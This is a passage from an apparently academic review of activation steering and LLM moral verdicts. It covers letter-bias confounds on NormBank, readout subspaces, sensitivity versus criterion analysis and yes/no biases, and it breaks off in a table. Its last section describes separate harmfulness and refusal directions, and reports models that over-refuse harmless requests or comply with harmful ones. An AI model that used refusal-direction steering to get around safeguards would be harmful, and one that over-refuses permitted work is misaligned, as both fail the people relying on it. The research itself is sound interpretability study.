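(The last three columns average over the five alternative assignments of labels to letters. The final column is the index effect minus the index advantage.)

Halfway through the model, the effect follows the meaning of the answer more than its letter, but by 62.5% of the depth it follows the letter more. With the original letters, the effect is nearly the same at both depths (0.238 and 0.241), so testing only those letters would not reveal this difference.

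The effect can again be split into a part s that follows the meaning and a part a that follows the letter. The share that follows the meaning is about 60% at half depth, 30% at 62.5%, 9% at 75% and zero at 87.5%. The 9% figure is uncertain, because two of the paper's other experiments put the semantic-label effect at that depth at about 0.02 instead of −0.02, which would raise the share to 22%. Probabilities also don't add as neatly as log probabilities, and at the three later depths the effect with the original letters is a fifth to a quarter larger than s + a.

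The pattern fits what Wong and colleagues found. Halfway through the model, the state before the answer may already contain the verdict but not yet its letter, so the remaining layers can still convert a changed verdict into whichever letter now stands for it. The sweep can't confirm this, because it changes both where the vector is read and where it is added. Reading a vector at half depth and adding it at three-quarters depth would separate the two. Layers also differ in how strongly they respond to an added vector of a given length, so vectors of equal length don't necessarily have equal effects.

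All four models come to follow the answer's letter more than its meaning, but at different depths. Llama and Mistral do so by 62.5% of the way through their layers, and Qwen and Gemma by 75%. All four still do at 87.5%.

### How much depth explains on Social Chemistry 101

Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near their middle layers on Social Chemistry 101. For these three models, the depth sweep suggests that the difference from the NormBank results may be largely due to which layers were steered.

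Qwen is different, because Gao and colleagues steered it at layer 20 on both datasets. When they assigned A to "bad", B to "good" and C to "ok", the effect followed the meaning more than the letter in all four models, so Qwen did this at a layer where its NormBank vectors favour the letter on average. Something besides depth must contribute, perhaps the dataset or the way of pairing cases. (Qwen also followed the meaning on the logic task, again at layer 20.)

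The steering strength also differed, with α = 1 on Social Chemistry 101 and α = 0.8 on NormBank, but this is a less likely explanation. As long as effects grow roughly in proportion to α, steering 25% more strongly enlarges both parts of the effect without changing which is larger. On NormBank validation prompts at α = 0.8, the letters' logits still changed by about 96% of what strict proportionality predicts, although individual prompts departed from the prediction more than at lower strengths.

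### Reading the vector before the options

If the vector contains the letter only because the model has already processed the key, then building the vector from a position before the key should remove the letter. Gao and colleagues built a second set of vectors at the scenario-end position, at the same layer as before, and added them at the pre-answer position. The index effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, a drop of 98.3%.

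The semantic-label effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, although an optimist about the appraisal reading would expect the meaning to remain once the letter has gone. A measure of how far steering moves the three options' probabilities in any direction fell by 91.5%, so the new vectors had very little effect of any kind. Rescaling the new vectors to the length of the old ones didn't help. The two sets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.18.

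This is good evidence that the letter part comes from the states after the key, but weak evidence that the model has no appraisal to steer at the end of the scenario. Later layers may not use information about the scenario if it is added at the token before the answer in the form it has at the scenario's last token. Gao and colleagues also added the vectors at the end of the scenario, but they report only that the index effect stayed near zero, as expected for a vector that contains no letter. A change made at three quarters of the depth can reach the answer only through the last quarter of the layers, and by then the model may have collected what it needs from the scenario.

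Two earlier results suggest that a different layer or a longer intervention might have worked. The foundation vectors in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also came from the last token of a scene, and at the best layer they changed questionnaire answers. Berg and Kaiser's steering over whole passages at the middle layer affected a later choice. Nobody has yet steered over the whole scenario at half depth on NormBank and then reassigned the letters.

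Reading early also has a practical drawback. Ye and colleagues found that the states just before an answer make the most effective steering vectors, and with lettered options those are also the states that contain the letter.

### Finding the directions that move the letters

Gao and colleagues next asked which part of a pre-answer vector produces the letter effect. To answer this, they first worked out which changes to the hidden state make a model favour one letter over another. For a prompt and two letters a and b, they computed the gradient

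g = ∇ₕ [z(a) − z(b)]

where h is the hidden state at the pre-answer position and z a letter's logit. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to h raises a over b fastest. It takes all the later layers into account, whereas the difference between the letters' output vectors, w(a) − w(b), describes only what happens at the last layer.

They computed gradients for all three pairs of letters, on up to 64 training prompts for each of the three vectors, and scaled each gradient to length one. Stacking the gradients as the rows of a matrix G, they applied a singular value decomposition:

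G = LΣRᵀ

The columns of R are perpendicular directions in the hidden state, ordered by how much of the gradients each accounts for. The first r columns span the readout subspace.

Because the gradients vary from prompt to prompt, Gao and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 directions and kept the smallest number that captured at least 90% of the gradients' squared length on separate validation prompts. The number was 4 for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen, out of several thousand dimensions. If every prompt had the same gradients, two directions would be enough, because three letters have only two independent differences between their logits.

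With U as the matrix of these directions, any steering vector splits into two perpendicular pieces:

v = UUᵀv + (v − UUᵀv)

The readout part is the piece of the vector inside the subspace, and the remainder is the rest. Gao and colleagues added each part separately, at its natural length, to prompts they had not used to find the subspace. The readout part, which has 15.4% of the vector's squared length, produced 96.3% of the full vector's index effect, while the remainder, which has 84.6% of the squared length, produced 1.0%.

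These numbers are less surprising than they sound. Gao and colleagues chose the subspace to contain whatever moves the letters, so some concentration of the effect there was bound to appear. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and only the first affects the letters. In the vector (3, 7), the first number accounts for 9 of the squared length of 58, or 15.5%, and for the whole effect on the letters.

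The split is still informative because a few directions estimated on other prompts were enough in every model. The readout part kept 93 to 104% of the index effect, depending on the model. It can exceed 100% because the remainder has a small opposite effect in Llama. The same subspace, estimated from A, B and C alone, also kept 95% of the effect with X/Y/Z and 83% with 1/2/3, although the effects were smaller with those labels.

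Random vectors inside the subspace, with the same length as the readout part, changed the options' probabilities almost as much overall, but their index effect was only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the readout part. The steering vector therefore points in the particular direction that favours the old target letter, rather than just disturbing a sensitive part of the hidden state.

### Steering with the letter directions alone

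If favouring a letter is enough to produce the NormBank pattern, a vector built only to favour a letter should produce it. Gao and colleagues built several such vectors and scaled each to the length of the ordinary steering vector.

| Vector | Index effect | Relative to the ordinary vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector | 0.215 | 1.00 |
| Average gradient | 0.417 | 1.94 |
| Leading direction of the gradients | 0.398 | 1.85 |
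| Readout part, stretched to full length | 0.390 | 1.81 |
| Difference of the letters' output vectors | 0.152 | 0.71 |
| Remainder, stretched to full length | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The average gradient is computed without comparing taboo and expected scenarios. It measures only how small changes in the hidden state affect the letters, yet its index effect is nearly twice that of the ordinary vector. It closely resembles the readout part (cosine similarity 0.85) but only moderately resembles the whole vector (0.33). An experimenter who saw only the gain under the original letters could easily mistake it for an excellent norm vector.

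The difference of output vectors works less well because a quarter of the layers lie between the intervention and the output. A direction that favours "A" at the last layer is not the best one for favouring it at an earlier layer.

### Does removing the letter part uncover the meaning?

Removing the letter part of the vector does not reveal a hidden effect of meaning. If the letter part were masking such an effect, as a defender of the appraisal reading might suspect, the remainder should follow the meaning. The remainder's semantic-label effect is 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector, and scaling the remainder up to the length of the whole vector raises its effect only to 0.007.

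The vector appears to contain more than a letter preference. When the answers are letters, a changed appraisal, too, can affect the output only by changing the letters' logits. The gradients should therefore pick up directions through which the verdict affects the letter, as well as directions that favour a letter whatever it means. Removing the subspace removes both. The readout part alone has a semantic-label effect of 0.011, about 60% of the whole vector's.

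A fairer test of the remainder would not use letters as answers. The ordinary NormBank vector steers the model toward the target meaning when the answers are label words or invented codewords, and the remainder might still do the same. Gao and colleagues tested the remainder only with letters and digits.

Two studies of other tasks show that the result depends heavily on which part of the steering vector is removed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, 2026) steered which of 15 software tools a model calls, for example a calendar instead of a weather service. They removed the part of each vector that lay along the tool names' output weights, then restored the vector's original length. At the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage over a push on the names, 92 to 100% of the switches between tools remained. At the last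 layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched.

The two operations differ, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the NormBank result, although it looks like the opposite. The output weights capture only the hidden state's direct influence on a token, which is all of its influence at the last layer but a small part of it in the middle layers. Gradients also capture the indirect influence. Wu and colleagues therefore show that mid-layer steering does more than push directly on the name, but not that it bypasses the preparation of the answer. Removing a gradient subspace instead would probably have eliminated much more of the effect.

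Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, removed a subspace of directions along which hidden states vary during generation on many different tasks. They found this subspace without using answer logits. Removing it took away about 15 to 16% of the squared length of their steering vectors, almost exactly the share that lies in the readout subspace on NormBank. Yet 81% of the steering effect remained on a yes/no task and 94% on a true/false task, and the effect grew by about half on a good/bad task, though all of these effects were small to begin with. The fraction of a vector removed is evidently a poor predictor of how much of its effect will be lost.

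### Averaging over all six keys

Gao and colleagues averaged their control vector over all six keys so that the letter would cancel, instead of cutting the letter out of a finished vector. The index advantage fell by different amounts in the four models.

| Model | Index advantage, ordinary vector | Index advantage, averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.655 | −2.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.482 | −0.170 |
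| Mistral-7B | 1.671 | 0.171 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.822 | −0.862 |
| Average | 0.580 | −0.956 |

(These are differences in log probability, so they can't be compared with the depth results.)

Mistral still follows the letter slightly, but its index advantage, by far the largest at the start, fell by nine tenths. The repair also makes the gain under the original letters much smaller, but not the gain on direct words.

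Averaging succeeds where removing the subspace fails because it cancels only what changes with the key and keeps a direction that changes the letters by changing the verdict. The result also shows that the key still affects the layers after three quarters of the depth. If the model had already looked up the letter by then, a single fixed vector could not favour A under one key and C under another.

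Before Gao and colleagues rescaled it, the averaged vector was about 75% as long as the vectors being averaged, so roughly 44% of their squared length had cancelled. Only about 15% of the ordinary vector's squared length lies in the readout subspace, the directions that affect the answer letters. Much of what depends on the key must therefore lie outside that subspace, perhaps as information about which line of the list the model has picked.

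The test of the averaged vector is not fully independent because it reuses the six assignments that went into the vector, although X/Y/Z and the digits were new. Balancing is worth doing, but Tan and colleagues found letter preferences despite it, so the finished vector still needs a test with reassigned letters.

Even a vector with no trace of an answer letter may not represent the concept it is named after. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from the end of written-out answers, so letters could not affect the vectors in the same way. They argue that such vectors mainly reflect how probable each answer already is under the model. In Gemma-3-4B, they tested a fixed vector built to favour correct answers on questions about social bias and safety, and it favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer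 was wrong.

If moral vectors behave in this way, a vector named "wrong" would strengthen whichever verdict the model was already inclined to give. On NormBank, the part of the effect that follows the meaning was about 30% larger on pairs the models already judged correctly, as this account predicts. But restricting the test further, to the pairs on which they were most confident, made almost no difference, although this account predicts that it would. Sorting the test cases by the model's unsteered verdict would check the idea directly.

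## Does steering change how cases compare, or shift every verdict alike?

A vector that makes a model more likely to call theft wrong may also make it more likely to call a gift to charity wrong. This could happen even if the vector's effect depends on what the answers mean, since it could favour "expected" or "wrong" whatever the scenario describes. The average shift towards a verdict therefore doesn't show whether the model now compares cases differently.

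### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory uses two quantities to describe decisions such as whether a faint sound was present. *Sensitivity* is how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart. The *criterion* is how much evidence the judge needs before giving a particular answer. For moral verdicts, sensitivity is how well a model tells worse acts from better ones, and the criterion is how readily it says "wrong".

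Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the theory to language models that must decide whether to act, using the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the moral case, H is the share of worse acts that the model calls wrong (hits), and F is the share of better acts that it calls wrong (false alarms). The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to say "wrong". Here are three invented results:

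| | Worse acts called wrong | Better acts called wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Steering lowers the criterion | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Steering raises sensitivity | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

An experimenter who tested only the worse acts would prefer the vector in the middle row, although it also makes the model condemn most of the better acts.

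Dong and colleagues also use a version for matched pairs that works directly with margins. If ℓ₁ is the margin for "wrong" on the worse act and ℓ₂ is the same margin on the better act, the difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ tracks sensitivity and the sum ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ tracks the criterion. For example, a vector that adds 2 to both margins raises the sum by 4 and leaves the difference unchanged.

A constant push on the answer words can't change the order in which a model ranks cases. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes the same point about models that judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A bias towards one answer shifts the criterion for all texts alike, so it can't explain why a model finds more evidence of AI authorship in the human texts than in the AI texts. If steering reorders moral cases, it must be doing something besides adding a constant.

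### What a uniform shift can mean

If steering leaves the order of the cases and the differences between them intact, the vector may have only raised the probability of "wrong", or it may have lowered the model's appraisal of every act by the same amount. Margins of 3 for theft and −1 for a gift to charity would become 5 and 1 in either case. The stance direction of Liga and colleagues raised the scores of both versions of a pair, which also fits either explanation.

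Researchers who study animals face a similar problem. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* describes how an animal's choices can shift in the same way whether it misperceives the stimulus or favours one of the responses. A simple two-choice task can't separate these two kinds of bias.

Dong and colleagues' steering experiments show that a uniform shift in verdicts can closely resemble the effect of changing an answer word's score. They trained a classifier to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers to questions such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room, and used its weights as a steering vector. On a separate benchmark about when to call a software tool, the vector moved the criterion towards acting in all five models in the main test. Sensitivity (d′) changed little, partly because they considered only steering strengths that kept it within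 25% of its original value. They then tuned the vector's sign and strength on fifty labelled examples from each of several benchmarks. Where the benchmark had a fixed answer token, adding a constant to that token's score worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

A further experiment suggests that the shift involved more than a preference for "Yes". Dong and colleagues trained copies of two models to imitate their steered versions, and other copies to imitate a version with a constant added to the logit of "Yes". On two benchmarks that don't use yes/no answers, the copies trained on steering moved further towards acting than those trained on the "Yes" push. In Qwen3-8B, though, the "Yes" copies moved half to three quarters as far. The benchmark questions concern tools rather than morals, but the results show that a uniform shift can combine a word preference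 with something more general.

### The same behaviour in two contexts

NormBank lends itself to a test of sensitivity because it contains the same behaviour in the same setting with different verdicts, such as the chef and the engineer who cook on a boat. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 1,532 pairs. For each scenario x, they computed the margin of the higher label over the lower one, where "expected" is higher than "normal" and "normal" is higher than "taboo":

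r(x) = s(higher label | x) − s(lower label | x)

Here s is a label's mean log probability. The change in separation for a pair is then

G = [r′(chef) − r′(engineer)] − [r(chef) − r(engineer)]

where r′ is the margin with steering. Suppose that r is 1.5 for the chef and −0.5 for the engineer, and that steering towards "expected" adds 3 to both. The engineer's verdict changes from taboo to expected, but the separation stays at 2, so G is zero.

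Gao and colleagues also counted how often a model ranks a pair correctly, meaning r is larger for the scenario with the higher label. The results below are changes relative to random vectors of the same length, averaged over four models. The separation for the original letters is calculated from the results for the individual models.

| Answer format | Correct rankings, ordinary vector (percentage points) | Correct rankings, balanced vector (percentage points) | Separation, ordinary vector |
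|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | −1.48 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| A and C swapped | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Direct words | −0.57 | −0.73 | +0.10 |
| Codewords | −0.17 | −0.66 | −0.08 |

Steering did not improve the ranking in any format. The largest loss, 1.48 points, is about 23 of the 1,532 pairs, and the ordinary vector's losses with swapped letters and codewords are small enough to be due to chance. The effect varied somewhat by model. With the original letters, the ordinary vector lowered Mistral's score by 3.0 points and Qwen's by 2.4, but raised Llama's by 0.75.

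The results for direct words show that a vector can favour the answer that means "expected" without making the model any better at recognising what is expected. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the ordinary vector raised the target's margin by 2.85 in this format. Here it widened the gap between matched cases by only 0.10, and the ranking became slightly worse. The balanced vector did no better, although most of its effect follows the meaning of the answers.

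This is weaker evidence against a changed appraisal than it may seem. Gao and colleagues add the same vector to both scenarios, whether or not the role matters. If the hidden state contains an evaluation on a scale from taboo to expected, adding the same vector should move the evaluations of the chef and the engineer by the same amount. The separation between them would change only if later layers processed the two altered states differently. The test therefore counts against the claim that steering makes a model attend more closely to context, but not against the claim that steering makes it evaluate everything as more acceptable.

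### Steering one scenario of a pair

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, appear to reach the opposite result. They took moral dilemmas in which one action breaks a rule and wrote variations that make breaking it more tempting. A variation might spell out the benefits, describe the suffering vividly, or turn strangers into the decision-maker's family. They measure context sensitivity as the probability of breaking the rule in the variation minus that probability in the original. They report that a steering vector can reliably raise or lower this difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

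But Sauter and Schirmer add the vector only to the variation and compare the result with the unsteered original. Any vector that made rule-breaking more likely everywhere would appear to increase context sensitivity in this comparison. As a control, they also added the vectors to the original dilemmas:

| Kind of variation | Rise per unit of strength, variation steered | Rise per unit of strength, original steered |
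|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Emotion | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Family and other close ties | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

(The rises are in the probability of breaking the rule.)

Steering has nearly the same effect whether or not the scenario contains the tempting detail. At strength 5, steering only the variation about consequences raises the measured sensitivity by about 11 percentage points, but the same slopes imply a change of −1.5 points if both scenarios are steered. Anyone using this vector in practice would presumably add it to every prompt, so the main effect would be a model more willing to break rules in general.

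This is unsurprising given how Sauter and Schirmer build the vector. They record the hidden states at the end of the prompt and weight each pair by how much the added detail raised the model's probability of choosing to break the rule. The average therefore gives more weight to whatever distinguishes a model about to choose the violation from one that is not.

### Rules, consequences and eight answer words

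Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, argues more directly that steering can act on some moral questions and not on others. The study crosses two factors. The first, which Shi calls reasoning style, is whether the question cites a rule ("Given the social rule that...") or asks about the outcomes and effects on the people involved. The second, polarity, is whether the correct answer is "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The scenarios come from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and *Moral Stories*, a collection of short narratives about social norms. The main test set has 60 items for each of the four combinations.

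Shi trained two classifiers on the hidden state at the last token, one to tell the two framings apart and one to tell the two polarities apart. The first classifier's weights gave the style direction, and the second's gave the polarity direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, positions along the style direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the polarity. Positions along the polarity direction correlated at 0.02 with the framing and 0.86 with the polarity. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, so these models do not represent the framing and the correct verdict on a single scale of strictness.

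The style direction may represent little more than the wording of the question. On 32 items that Shi wrote with new phrasings, the classifier identified the framing of 19, while a keyword search identified 24. The direction also did not predict which style of reasoning a model would use on neutral prompts. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to the framing, not that they have adopted a moral theory.

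To measure verdicts, Shi uses eight words:

LD = log P("Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" or "yes") − log P("Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" or "no")

Each P is the total probability of four words. No answer letters are involved, which removes the problem with the NormBank vectors, but a vector that favours "acceptable" or "yes" would still raise LD on every item. The main results for the style direction in Qwen are as follows:

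| Items | Strength | Mean change in LD |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-framed, correct answer "acceptable" | +60 | +2.03 |
| Rule-framed, correct answer "unacceptable" | +60 | +2.88 |
| Consequence-framed, correct answer "acceptable" | −60 | −0.64 |
| Consequence-framed, correct answer "unacceptable" | −60 | −1.38 |

(The strengths look large because Shi ran the models in a compressed 4-bit format with very long hidden states. At 60, the added vector is about 14% as long as a typical hidden state.)

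Shi confirms in the paper's discussion that a steering strength of +60 raises LD in all four groups. The table appears to show steering making the model more permissive about rules and less permissive about consequences, but this is because the strength changes sign halfway down. Shi steered the consequence-framed items in the opposite direction, so their LD fell.

Shi also reports that at +60, LD rose by an average of 2.24 over all items whose correct answer is "acceptable". The rule-framed half rose by 2.03, so the consequence-framed half must have risen by about 2.46. At the same strength, steering therefore pushes towards "acceptable" about equally strongly for both framings.

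The shift is not perfectly uniform. At +60, the unacceptable rule-framed items rose by 0.85 more than the acceptable ones, narrowing the gap between them. At −60, the unacceptable consequence-framed items fell by 0.74 more than the acceptable ones, widening the gap. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors. In signal-detection terms, steering this model towards "acceptable" seems to reduce its sensitivity slightly.

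Two further checks give the style direction only modest support. At strengths of ±40, it changed LD by an average of 1.72 in absolute value, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random vectors. This is clearly a larger effect than a random disturbance has, but so would be the effect of steering that only made the word "acceptable" more or less likely. Shi also found that removing the style or the polarity direction from the hidden state at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi suggests that the model also stores the same information elsewhere. Another possibility is that the model makes little use of these directions unless an experimenter adds them.

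### Do the conflict pairs rule out an acceptance bias?

Shi's main evidence against a general bias towards acceptance comes from ten pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine that both a 70-year-old patient and a 10-year-old child need, and the older patient was first on the waiting list. The correct answer is that giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable in the version where the doctor must follow the order of the list, but unacceptable in the version which mentions that the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

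At a steering strength of +60, three of the ten answers to rule-framed questions changed, raising accuracy from 40% to 70%. None of the ten answers to consequence-framed questions changed, so accuracy stayed at 80%, although LD rose by an average of 2.61. Shi argues that the direction must act specifically on rule-framed questions, because a general acceptance bias would have changed answers in both groups proportionally.

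This does not follow, because an answer changes only if the push carries it across zero. Suppose that steering adds exactly 2.6 to the log-odds of "acceptable" on four invented questions:

| Question | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-framed, first | −1.2 | +1.4 | Changes to "acceptable" |
| Rule-framed, second | −2.1 | +0.5 | Changes to "acceptable" |
| Consequence-framed, first | −4.8 | −2.2 | Stays "unacceptable" |
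| Consequence-framed, second | +1.7 | +4.3 | Stays "acceptable" |

The same push changes only the rule-framed answers because the number of changes depends on how many questions of each kind start with log-odds between −2.6 and 0. A general acceptance bias would change equal numbers of answers in the two groups only if both started equally close to the threshold, and Shi's results suggest that they did not. In the main test set, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 10% on 59% of items. If nearly all the remaining probability went to "unacceptable", those items had log-odds below −2.2, so a push of 2.6 would leave many of their answers unchanged.

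Shi similarly suggests that the answers to the consequence-framed questions didn't change because the model was already so confident in them that even strong steering could not change them. This ceiling effect is plausible, but it undermines the argument because it would explain the difference between the groups without any effect specific to rules. Shi also reports a "rule-acceptance bias", in which adding the style direction makes the model judge all four groups of items as more acceptable, and attributes it to the model having learned in training to associate rule-framed questions with permission. This is close to the general bias that the conflict pairs were supposed to exclude.

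The counts are also very small. If three changed answers were spread randomly over the 20 questions, all three would fall on rule-framed questions about 11% of the time. Comparing LD shifts between the two groups would be more informative than counting changed answers, and Shi describes those shifts as comparable.

The polarity direction is a better candidate for an effect that depends on the framing. Among items whose correct answer is "acceptable", adding it at +60 raised LD by 1.11 when the question cited a rule and lowered it by 0.41 when the question asked about consequences. A constant push can't move two groups in opposite directions. But the fall is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), so it needs replication.

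Shi's comparison of layers is weaker evidence because it conflicts with the main results. In that comparison, steering along the style direction at +60 in layer 10 lowered LD by 1.08 on acceptable rule-framed items and raised it by 0.92 on acceptable consequence-framed ones. The main experiment used the same model, layer and strength, but there LD rose by 2.03 on those rule-framed items. Reversing the sign of the vector would not reconcile the results, because LD moved in opposite directions for the two framings in the layer comparison but in the same direction in the main experiment. Steering all four groups at both +60 and −60, and publishing the shift for every item, would show whether the style direction changes how the cases compare.

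## Reversed questions: when "yes" means wrong

Shi's measure of verdicts can't distinguish a more permissive model from one that is only more likely to say "yes", so it helps to ask both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this wrong?" A harsher appraisal should make "yes" less probable after the first question and more probable after the second, whereas a push towards "yes" makes it more probable after both.

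### Splitting the effect into two parts

Take the office worker's box of pens again, and let the margin be log P(yes) − log P(no). Without steering, it is 0.5 for "Is this wrong?" and −0.5 for "Is this acceptable?", so the model mildly condemns the act either way. Three invented vectors each add 2.0 to the first margin:

| Vector | "Yes" to "Is this wrong?" | "Yes" to "Is this acceptable?" |
|---|---|---|
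| None | 62% | 38% |
| Harsher appraisal | 92% | 8% |
| Push towards "yes" | 92% | 82% |
| Some of both | 92% | 57% |

An experimenter who asked only whether the act is wrong could not tell the three apart. Let s be the part of the effect that condemns the act and b the part that favours "yes":

change after "Is this wrong?" = b + s

change after "Is this acceptable?" = b − s

Half the sum of the two changes is b, and half the difference is s. The last vector changes the margins by 2.0 and 0.8, so b is 1.4 and s is 0.6. Averaging the two changes as shifts towards condemning the act (2.0 and −0.8) also gives 0.6. The steered model tends to call taking the pens both wrong and acceptable, yet its appraisal has become somewhat harsher. Therefore, contradictory answers alone don't show that steering left the appraisal unchanged.

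The calculation assumes that the push towards "yes" is equally strong after both questions. It also treats "wrong" and "acceptable" as opposites, although someone might think that taking a few pens is slightly wrong but acceptable. Using several wordings of each question would make the estimate depend less on any one pair. As with reassigned letters, s could also come from a vector that pushes the model towards condemnation whatever the scenario.

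### Models that answer "no" both ways

Language models give inconsistent answers to reversed moral questions even without steering. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes the studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first study, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample judged 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group. In the second study, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and recruited another 474 people. The third study used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

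The models leaned towards "no", whichever judgment it expressed. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on it. On the Reddit cases, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

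If the largest figure means that a model endorses a course of action 33.7 points less often when endorsing it requires a "yes", an otherwise undecided model would endorse it about 33% of the time in that form and 67% when endorsing it requires a "no". This corresponds to a push of 0.7 towards "no" in log odds. Like an unsteered preference for a letter, the push cancels when an experimenter subtracts margins, but not in a count of changed answers.

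Cheung and colleagues also found a bias towards doing nothing. On average, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, and about half the time when it required action. Changing "Do you quit?" to "Do you stay?" therefore reverses the meaning of "yes" and also turns a question about acting into one about doing nothing. "Is this wrong?" and "Is this acceptable?" avoid this problem because both ask about the same act.

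In the fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. The bias towards "no" therefore probably comes from chatbot training, which most of the models in steering experiments have had.

The bias also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Daniel Braun, 2025; not the Braun who wrote the thesis on steering vectors) found that models lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. Dong and colleagues found the same in some unsteered models when they asked about tools. These models answered "yes" only 15 to 20% of the time when asked whether using a tool was a wise choice, which makes them look reluctant to use it. But they also answered "yes" mostly 9 to 26% of the time when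 asked whether using it was unwise, a mistake or something to avoid, which makes them look eager.

### The bias has several sources

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models, using many reworded and reordered versions of each question. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no":

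z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first quantity estimates the model's stance, and the second estimates its preference for "yes". If a model endorses an action 30% of the time when "yes" means endorsement and 80% of the time when "no" does, its stance is 0.1, which is close to neutral, and its preference for "yes" is −0.5.

Part of b may come from the order of the options, because "yes" usually comes before "no", so Huang also tested the questions with "no" first. The average of the two values of b is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of its position. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total b of −0.91 consisted of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. Reasoning before the answer brought the total 0.70 closer to zero. Steering experiments that measure the margin at the first answer token don't let the model reason beforehand, so they may test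 models in the condition where this bias is largest.

Other models behave differently, and Claude Sonnet 5 leans towards "yes". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning shows almost no preference between the two words (−0.03). But when Huang replaced them with neutral labels and balanced the labels and their order, this model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A bias against the word "yes" may have masked this tendency in the ordinary format. In steering experiments, a b of zero may therefore hide two opposite effects. The estimate of s is safer, because a tendency to affirm any proposal cancels out of it, as does a preference for the word "yes".

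The size of the bias also depends on the case. Huang models the two probabilities as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/k)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the wording, and k sets how gradually the answer changes with the stance. With m = 0.4 and k = 0.2, a nearly neutral stance of 0.1 gives 92% and 18%, a huge gap. A firm stance of 0.9 gives 99.8% and 92%. A reversed-question test on clear-cut cases such as those in ETHICS could therefore miss a strong push towards "yes" if it measured probabilities. The log odds differ by 4 in both cases, which is a good reason to measure margins.

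### Asking whether a request could cause harm

No published study appears to have steered a model's moral verdicts and then asked both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this wrong?" about the same scenarios. The closest experiment concerns harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that refuse to explain how to make a bomb represent that the request is harmful or only that they should refuse it.

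They examined hidden states at two tokens, the last one of the user's instruction and the last one of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the instruction. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, and these mistakes make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. When a model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but its hidden state at the end of the prompt resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted.

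The *harmfulness direction* is the average hidden state at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. The *refusal direction* leads from requests the model accepts to requests it refuses. Zhao and colleagues report that the two are nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals alone which one changes the model's judgment.

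Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request normally leads to a refusal, but here the correct response to one is a word that usually opens a compliant answer. They give these examples:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
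|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

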